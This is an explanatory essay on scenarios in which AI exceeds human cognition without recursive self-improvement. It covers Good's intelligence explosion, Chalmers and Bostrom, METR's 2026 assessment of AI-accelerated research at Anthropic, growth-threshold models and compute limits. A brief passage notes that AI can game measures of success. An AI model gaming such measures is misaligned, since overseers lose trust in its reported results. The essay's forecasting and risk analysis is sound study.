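# Scenarios for AI systems exceeding human cognition without recursive self-improvement

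## What it means to surpass human cognition without recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does most of the work of designing its successors, and each successor is better at designing the next. Many forecasts of superhuman AI depend on it. In these forecasts, people build a machine about as capable as themselves, the machine takes over the research that produced it, and AI then far surpasses humans, perhaps within months or even days.

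Researchers have described several ways for AI to surpass human cognition without recursive self-improvement. Engineers could train larger models on larger computers, find a better learning method, or run a million copies of a human-level system that work together. AI may still help with the research in these scenarios, but never enough to keep progress accelerating. Surpassing humans in these ways usually takes years or decades. These scenarios matter for planning because AI could exceed the human level even if it cannot keep improving itself.

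### Good's argument and the step to drop

The standard argument for recursive self-improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than any person.
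3. The machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, and so on.
4. The result is an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and accelerating rise in machine ability that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Scenarios without recursive self-improvement drop step 3 but can still end with machines above the human level, because people do all the designing in step 1. In Good's own account, people get there without a loop. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected people to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then, for a small further percentage of the cost, a "baby Newton" or better. Only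 after that would they teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. In the 1965 paper, Good responds to a critic who had objected that nobody needs a machine with ordinary human intelligence, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the money.

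Good had no evidence for either cost estimate, and in 1962 he guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely. But the estimates show that Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, thought ordinary engineering and a bigger budget would make machines more intelligent than people before the explosion began.

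### Other routes past the human level

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He grouped the networks and interfaces under "intelligence amplification" and thought this would be easier than pure AI, since it starts from human minds that already work. But he expected a runaway whichever route came first, so his list supports only the claim that there are several ways to surpass human intelligence, not that progress afterwards would be gradual.

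The philosopher David Chalmers separated the two claims in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Getting from AI to AI+ requires only an "extendible method", his term for a way of making intelligent systems that its users can easily improve. Human reproduction does not qualify, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably does, because if it produces a human-level system, engineers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training to get a more intelligent one. Good's loop begins only at the next step, from AI+ to AI++.

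Chalmers argued that people could extend a method some distance past the human level, but not that they could extend it all the way to superintelligence (AI++). The case for reaching superintelligence without recursive self-improvement therefore needs further evidence about the particular method.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covers a similar range of routes, and adds a simple way to compare them:

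rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. In Bostrom's equation, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, that the equation is true by definition. It is still useful because the effort can come from anyone. If people supply all of it, intelligence can rise quickly as long as they supply a lot or recalcitrance is low. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low for hardware, where a project can grow by orders of magnitude by buying more machines. He thought it was high for organisations, because people put vast effort into improving them and the world becomes only a couple of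 per cent more productive each year.

Bostrom placed the start of recursive self-improvement at a "crossover", the point past which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He expected AI to reach the human level first and the crossover some time later, so even in his account AI passes people before recursive self-improvement begins. He and his critics disagree about how long this interval lasts. Bostrom thought it likely that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within minutes to years, though he could not exclude decades or longer. Grace was not persuaded, and thought the most controversial assumption was that fast progress before the crossover will either turn explosive by itself or soon reach the crossover.

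### How far above people

"Surpassing human cognition" can mean outperforming one expert at one task or whole professions at everything. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes definitions that separate these meanings. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks. A program such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is narrowly superhuman because it exceeds people in one field and does nothing else.

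One definition of superintelligence sets a very high bar. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, roughly the effort of an entire specialised research field, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so the bar would keep moving without a fixed date. Experts with no limits on time and tools could also build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

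Many possible systems fall between AGI and this bar, including one that matches human experts in every field and many versions of Chalmers's AI+. Evidence that AI can outperform any single researcher is therefore not evidence that it can outperform a research field. Systems will also pass these thresholds in some abilities before others. Current models already exceed people in many respects but fall short in others, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

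There are four proposed pathways from AGI to superintelligence: more scale, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI agents, and recursive improvement. Only recursive improvement depends on a feedback loop by definition, though the pathways could run in parallel and speed each other up.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

People disagree about how much "recursive self-improvement" covers. In the narrow sense, it means AI systems producing better code and designs for the next AI systems. Genewein and colleagues call this "genetic" improvement and add two more kinds, modelled on the ways human abilities have grown. In "memetic" improvement, a system produces data such as proofs, software tools or records of its own reasoning, and it or a later system learns from them, as AlphaZero learned chess from games against itself. In "cooperative" improvement, agents divide labour and specialise,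 which lets them get more done with the same resources. They can then put what they save into more agents and finer specialisation.

A good argument for the wide sense is that human brains have changed little in recent history, and people became more capable mostly through books, tools and specialised jobs. AI's gains could also compound through feedback from data or specialisation. But the wide sense includes almost any system that learns from its own output, and it obscures Good's question of what happens when machines take over the design of machines.

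The strict sense of recursive self-improvement is the better one for sorting scenarios. A program that learns from its own games does not qualify, because people designed the way it learns. Neither does a model that people train on text from an earlier model, or a team of AI agents that becomes more productive by dividing its work. AI-assisted research does not qualify either, because people direct the work and AI does part of it, such as writing code, tuning a model's settings or helping to lay out a chip.

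A drawback of this choice is that several of the scenarios classed here as lacking recursive self-improvement would include it under the wide sense. The boundary is also unclear when an AI system chooses the training data for its successor, since choosing that data is a large part of designing a model.

### Three ways the loop can be missing

An AI system can do useful AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires a self-sustaining loop, in which AI's contributions to AI research are enough to keep progress accelerating even if computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed. This loop can be absent for three different reasons.

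In one scenario, AI exceeds human cognition but contributes nothing to AI research. Chalmers noted that intelligence may not come with skill at design. A system could far exceed people at predicting protein shapes and still be unable to build a better version of itself. This scenario fits narrow systems well but no longer fits leading general models, which already do some of the work of AI research.

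**AI contributes too little.** Grace gives the example of Google's staff, who use the company's own search engine. If they spend 0.5% of their working time on searches and the company makes searching 10% faster, they save 0.05% of their time. This feedback brings the next improvement forward very slightly, far too little to matter. Returns can also shrink from one generation to the next. In an example from Chalmers, a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

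Chalmers doubted that returns would shrink like this, because small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Genewein and colleagues leave the question open. AI research may get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, and even very fast digital researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. But better AI may need fewer experiments. Only measurement can settle which effect is larger, and AI companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own research.

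**People refuse to close the loop.** Governments or companies might forbid AI systems to direct AI research, or might slow the whole field after an accident or a public backlash. Chalmers thought that a lack of will, or active prevention, was most likely to stop an intelligence explosion. Vinge thought prevention hopeless, because advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Cadets and staff at West Point similarly told Chalmers that they did not expect the US government to block such research, because a foreign power might then get there first. A refusal is also less secure than the other two reasons, because it lasts only as long as everyone able to close the loop goes along with it, whereas diminishing returns would hold back every laboratory.

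### Why gradual does not mean slow

Under linear growth, a system gains the same amount every year, and under exponential growth it gains the same percentage. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the system improves, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Chalmers quotes an example in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on. The table compares this pattern with the other two, with ability starting at 1 in each case.

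| Years passed | Linear (adds 1 every two years) | Exponential (doubles every two years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | |

After one year, the hyperbolic column is the lowest of the three, so early measurements are a poor guide to which kind of growth is under way. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about forecasting AI. They also expect any real process to run into limits and level off long before it reaches infinity.

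Bostrom's ratio, effort divided by difficulty, helps to explain the columns. The ratio stays constant in the linear case, grows in proportion to the system's ability in the exponential case, and grows in proportion to the square of that ability in the hyperbolic case. A loop can produce hyperbolic growth if smarter systems both supply more effort and make the remaining problems easier, but it can also produce linear growth if problems get harder as fast as the effort increases. Exponential growth doesn't require a loop, because investors who raise their spending by a fixed percentage each year can produce it.

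Genewein and colleagues estimate from recent trends that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year and that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplied together and rounded down, these rates give a tenfold annual rise in effective compute, meaning available computation adjusted for better algorithms. Ten years at that rate would bring a ten-billion-fold increase. They calculate that even if spending stopped growing, an AI job costing $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Ability may rise much more slowly than effective compute. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, a tenfold annual rise would increase ability only linearly.

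A scenario is gradual if AI takes years or decades to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. A gradual scenario could therefore take ten years, about as long as it takes to train a surgeon.

These scenarios can be compared on four points. The first is what drives the gains, whether more computing power, a new method, more copies of the same system, or something else. The second is who does the research and how much of it AI does. The third is how fast ability grows and whether it would keep growing if budgets stopped rising. The fourth is what the scenario's proponents claim will follow for research, jobs and public institutions. Those claims need separate evidence, because how fast AI improves does not determine how quickly firms, professions and governments will adopt it.

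## AI-assisted research at Anthropic in 2026 and whether it sustains itself

By autumn 2026, AI systems were doing a large part of the research that goes into new AI systems. If this were already a self-sustaining loop, the scenarios without one would be out of date. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Outside researchers spent eleven weeks there and estimated that its progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. However, a loop too weak to sustain itself could also produce a speedup that large.

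### What METR found at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the abilities and risks of AI models. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny summarized the work in a news piece, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

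METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a checkable answer) at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

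The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case 1.9 is too high, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. If the pace is instead 1.4 times what it was, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. New methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that several measures of ability began to rise faster in 2024, around the release of the first reasoning models,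 which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Outsiders cannot check METR's judgement about the cause. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

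Anthropic gave a similar estimate in a public document in August, saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The two estimates are not independent, because METR used Anthropic's data. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

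The result surprised some close observers of the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looks only at released models could still argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with the models Anthropic keeps for internal use.

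### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on AI-assisted research in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and where the company's compute goes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

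To get these figures, Anthropic sampled its internal records from July and listed about 15,000 research tasks, which it sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it was automated. Anthropic's models were therefore measuring their own contribution. The tasks in the index also vary in importance. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

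OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that coding-agent use by the top tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

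Such figures mostly measure research inputs. Researchers running seven times as many agents could learn much less than seven times as much. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind these metrics because research has many other bottlenecks.

Estimates of how much AI increases each researcher's output vary widely. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, if the code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelvefold, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. But staff estimates are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey,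 it objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### The threshold for a self-sustaining loop

Economists have a standard model of research that gives an exact condition for a self-sustaining loop. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers have adapted it to AI. Let *A* stand for software quality, meaning how much AI work a given amount of compute yields. Then:

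rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*L* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, the return to effort, measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress, and a lower value means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Now suppose AI supplies all the research effort. The effort then equals the compute available, *C*, multiplied by the software quality, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Put this into the equation and divide both sides by *A*:

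growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If compute is fixed, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and the loop sustains itself. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

If β = 1 and λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. If λ is 1.3 instead, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last, so if the first took 12 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 64 months.

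| Months needed for | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd doubling | 14.8 | 12 | 9.7 |
| 3rd doubling | 18.2 | 12 | 7.9 |
| 5th doubling | 27.6 | 12 | 5.2 |
| 10th doubling | 78 | 12 | 1.8 |
| First ten doublings | 363 | 120 | 56 |
| All doublings | no limit | no limit | 64 |

In Jones's model, λ cannot exceed 1, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. But the pattern depends only on the difference between λ and β, so λ = 0.8 with β = 0.5 gives the same shrinking times as the last column.

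A loop that fails this test can still have a large effect. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, and AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. Progress at first runs about five times as fast as before (10^0.7). It then slows with every improvement, returning to the old pace only when the software is about 200 times better. Someone who measured progress early in that period might mistake the acceleration for the start of an explosion.

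METR's doubling does not show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold, because METR compared the speed of progress in two periods when compute was growing and people were directing the research. The threshold concerns what would happen to that speed if compute were held fixed.

### Falling research productivity

Ideas have become harder to find in many fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling computer chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

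Falling research productivity is compatible with a self-sustaining loop if the fall is not too steep, so the outcome for AI depends on how steep it is in AI software. In Jones's model, growth stays steady when λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so λ was about five times β. If chip density had fed back into research effort the way software quality does in the AI model, the field would have easily passed the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, which requires λ to exceed β. The US economy as a whole falls short of that threshold, since Bloom and colleagues' figures put λ at only about a third of β.

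In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, tries to estimate this for AI. He thinks a single measure of software quality leaves out something important, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

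A self-sustaining loop needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates how many times efficiency and capability each double when cumulative research effort doubles once. Both numbers have to exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself.

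The central estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold, so small errors in the data could move it to either side. When Tadepalli ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their ranges of uncertainty, the loop sustained itself in 49% of runs.

### Compute as a bottleneck

Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute they need for experiments. An AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. If the supply of compute is fixed, fast AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run.

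The effect on the threshold can be large. Suppose experiment compute and research labour matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. With compute fixed, doubling labour multiplies effort by only about 1.4, which halves the return to labour. In the earlier example with λ = 1.3, the return falls to 0.65. This is below β, so progress slows instead of accelerating, and each doubling takes 1.27 times as long as the last.

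This assumes that labour can partly replace compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions. Above 1, abundant labour can make up for scarce compute indefinitely. If the two inputs start with equal weight, ten times as much labour with the same compute speeds research up by:

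- about 4.6 times at an elasticity of 2.6
- about 3.2 times at 1
- about 1.8 times at 0.5, where no amount of labour can do better than 2
- not at all at 0

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their estimate was about 2.6 when they measured compute by its total quantity, but about zero when they measured it by how many experiments a company could run at the size of the leading models. Which estimate is closer to right depends on whether methods that work on small models reliably work on large ones. If they do, researchers can test many ideas with little compute; otherwise they have to test at full size, and each experiment needs more compute as models grow.

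The findings at Anthropic are some evidence against the lower estimate. If research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, and compute was the scarce one, extra AI labour could not have doubled the pace. But METR's confidence about compute concerns training compute, and a company can also give its researchers more compute for experiments. An elasticity of 0.5 would also fit a large early gain followed by a ceiling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so others cannot tell how much this finding depends on the company's plans to buy more compute.

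### Why some expect the loop to fade

Specialists draw very different conclusions from the same developments. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some participants expected fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, while others saw AI's part in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is to sustain itself. METR's assessment, published two months later, does not refute him, since feedback well below that threshold can still double the pace for a while. The best reply to Naam is that the feedback may be getting stronger. Claude's share of leading roles at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If the feedback doubled in strength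 every year, it would be five times stronger in a little over two years and ten times stronger in a little over three. But nobody has measured that rate, and leading more tasks does not strengthen the feedback by the same proportion.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, describes the process as "lossy" self-improvement, in which models help people build better models but friction wastes some of the benefit each time. The dispute is partly about terminology. METR notes that Lambert reserves "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, while others use it for any feedback. There is also a real disagreement about how large the losses are, because losses alone do not stop a loop. If each improvement would make the next one three times as large without friction, and friction wastes half of that, the next improvement is still one and a half times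 as large. Lambert's view requires the losses to outweigh the gains, which is the threshold question in other terms.

Ord also points out that the standard equation assumes better software speeds up research immediately, but a company has to design, train, test and deploy a new model before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He shows that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time stays fixed, this cannot happen, however large the improvements become.

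In the example with λ = 1.3, the 13th doubling takes about a month and the 30th less than a day. A company that needs at least a month to train and test a model could not follow that curve for long. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when companies can no longer shorten this cycle.

Progress could still be fast. Even with a fixed cycle, growth could stay faster than exponential if each new model brought a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord gives several equations for such growth that never reach infinity. He also points out that the standard model describes only efficiency, so it may underestimate an AI that also becomes more intelligent. His argument rules out the most extreme version of the intelligence explosion, but several very fast years could still put AI far ahead of people, even if the acceleration then stopped.

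### Why others expect superintelligence soon

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, considers it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up human researchers by much more than that:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to double.
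2. Software progress itself needs both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months at the new pace, the gain in labour may have to be about tenfold.

Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She thinks Anthropic could hardly have achieved it by hiring, because a team of ten does not do ten times as much valuable work as one person. She writes that if better models speed up research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

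The tenfold figure is very uncertain, as Cotra acknowledges, and because it is inferred from METR's doubling, it isn't separate evidence for that doubling. It also depends heavily on the second step. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1, no increase in labour could make software progress three times as fast, because the limit is two. The third step can also count against her forecast. If ideas run out faster at the higher speed, AI has to contribute more each month just to keep progress at twice the old rate, and her forecast requires it to contribute considerably more than that.

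Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

Patel's main reason is that AI research suits the strengths of current systems. They do best on problems with checkable answers, and AI researchers can check a new training method by measuring how well the resulting model predicts unseen text. Researchers also do not need a deep theory of why the method works. Many advances come from persistently combining known ideas. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Several of its ingredients were familiar by 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier.

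Patel answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, who uses AI at work every day, sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. He thinks being good at AI research is enough, because better learning methods tend to work in many fields. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, for example, and it later proved useful for generating images.

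Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work is finding a measure of success that an AI cannot game and producing the data to go with it. Patel replies that researchers can use several measures at once, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. On data, he cites a study he helped fund, which compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering and artificially generated text, and AI researchers can do that work without expertise in any other subject.

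These replies make a good case that AI could automate much of AI research, but they cover less about how quickly the returns would then shrink. Patel's forecast may not require a self-sustaining loop. He expects one year of automated research to bring as much progress as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and a strong temporary boost could be enough for that. A loop with λ below β could carry AI past the best human experts and then slow down. Superintelligence could therefore arrive as soon as Cotra and Patel expect, even without an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

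### What better data could settle

Scenarios without a self-sustaining loop remain plausible, but the evidence from 2026 makes it hard to defend any in which AI adds almost nothing to AI research. METR's economists list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data or compute and skills that don't carry over between kinds of algorithms. They find none of these reasons overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

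The rate at which software becomes more efficient would be the most useful thing to measure, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, the loop never sustains itself when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of the range, and sustains itself 85% of the time when progress is in the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Anthropic has estimates of its own algorithmic progress, which METR saw but could not publish.

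## More computing power, larger models and more data

The most direct way past the human level is to keep training larger models on more data with more computing power, which has worked so far. People directed this work throughout the last decade, and it can continue even if AI does none of the research. How far it leads depends on how long the supply of compute can keep growing and what abilities the extra compute adds.

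### How fast effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute rises tenfold a year through cheaper hardware (1.5 times a year), growing investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). The hardware trend has held for six decades and the investment trend for about one. The figure for algorithms is based partly on the drop in computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Most of that gain came from many small changes, with few breakthroughs.

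Before rounding, the three factors multiply to 11.25. The table shows what is left when one or two of the trends stop.

| What keeps improving | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 11.25 times | 32 billion times |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 3.4 million times |
| Hardware and investment | 3.75 times | 550,000 times |
| Hardware alone | 1.5 times | 58 times |

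If algorithms stopped improving, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 3.75 a year. If companies also stopped increasing their spending, it would grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, because better hardware would give them more compute for the same money.

The investment factor already looks too high for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, so spending on them must have grown only about 1.7 times a year. Effective compute would then grow about 7.5 times a year if algorithmic progress contributes a factor of 3, or 15 times if it contributes a factor of 6, as some of the highest estimates suggest. The largest training runs have grown faster than chip sales, at 5 times a year since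 2020, because companies also use more chips for each run and train for longer.

### Cheap cognitive work without better models

The cost of a fixed job depends only on hardware and algorithms. Genewein and colleagues assume that it falls by a factor of 4 each year, slightly less than the factor of 4.5 in the table. At that rate, the $1 billion job in their example would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten.

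If algorithms stopped improving and only hardware got cheaper, the same job would still cost about $17 million after ten years.

Genewein and colleagues call the likely result "cognitive industrialization", in which work that AI can do today only at great expense becomes a commodity sold by several suppliers. They expect this even if the best models never improve, because the abilities AI already has would still become cheaper to use. Their examples include AI runs that translated a 500,000-line software project into another programming language in under two weeks, or found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. In principle, almost anyone could eventually start such a run for a few dollars.

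Prices have recently fallen even faster than this. Since 2023, the price of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen by an estimated factor of 5 to 13 a year, though competition between suppliers explains part of the drop. But the price of compute can rise when demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

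Genewein and colleagues give other reasons why cognitive work may not get as cheap as the example suggests. Much of the useful work may need larger models, especially in contests such as cyber-defence, where attackers upgrade too. Companies may also spend their new compute on research or simulations instead of serving customers. And tasks that only people can do would slow the rest of the work.

Cheap work of this kind would supply today's abilities in enormous quantities without making any single system more intelligent. What many copies could achieve together is a separate question. For the best systems to surpass people in ability, extra compute has to make them better as well as more numerous.

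### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its training data and the compute that went into it. Researchers find them by training many models and fitting a curve, which is usually close to a power law:

error = a × C^(−b)

*C* is training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. A language model's error measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If *b* were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the error by about 11%, and the next 11% would take another tenfold increase. Scaling laws also help developers divide a budget between a bigger model and more data. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model outperformed larger ones because it was trained on more data for its size.

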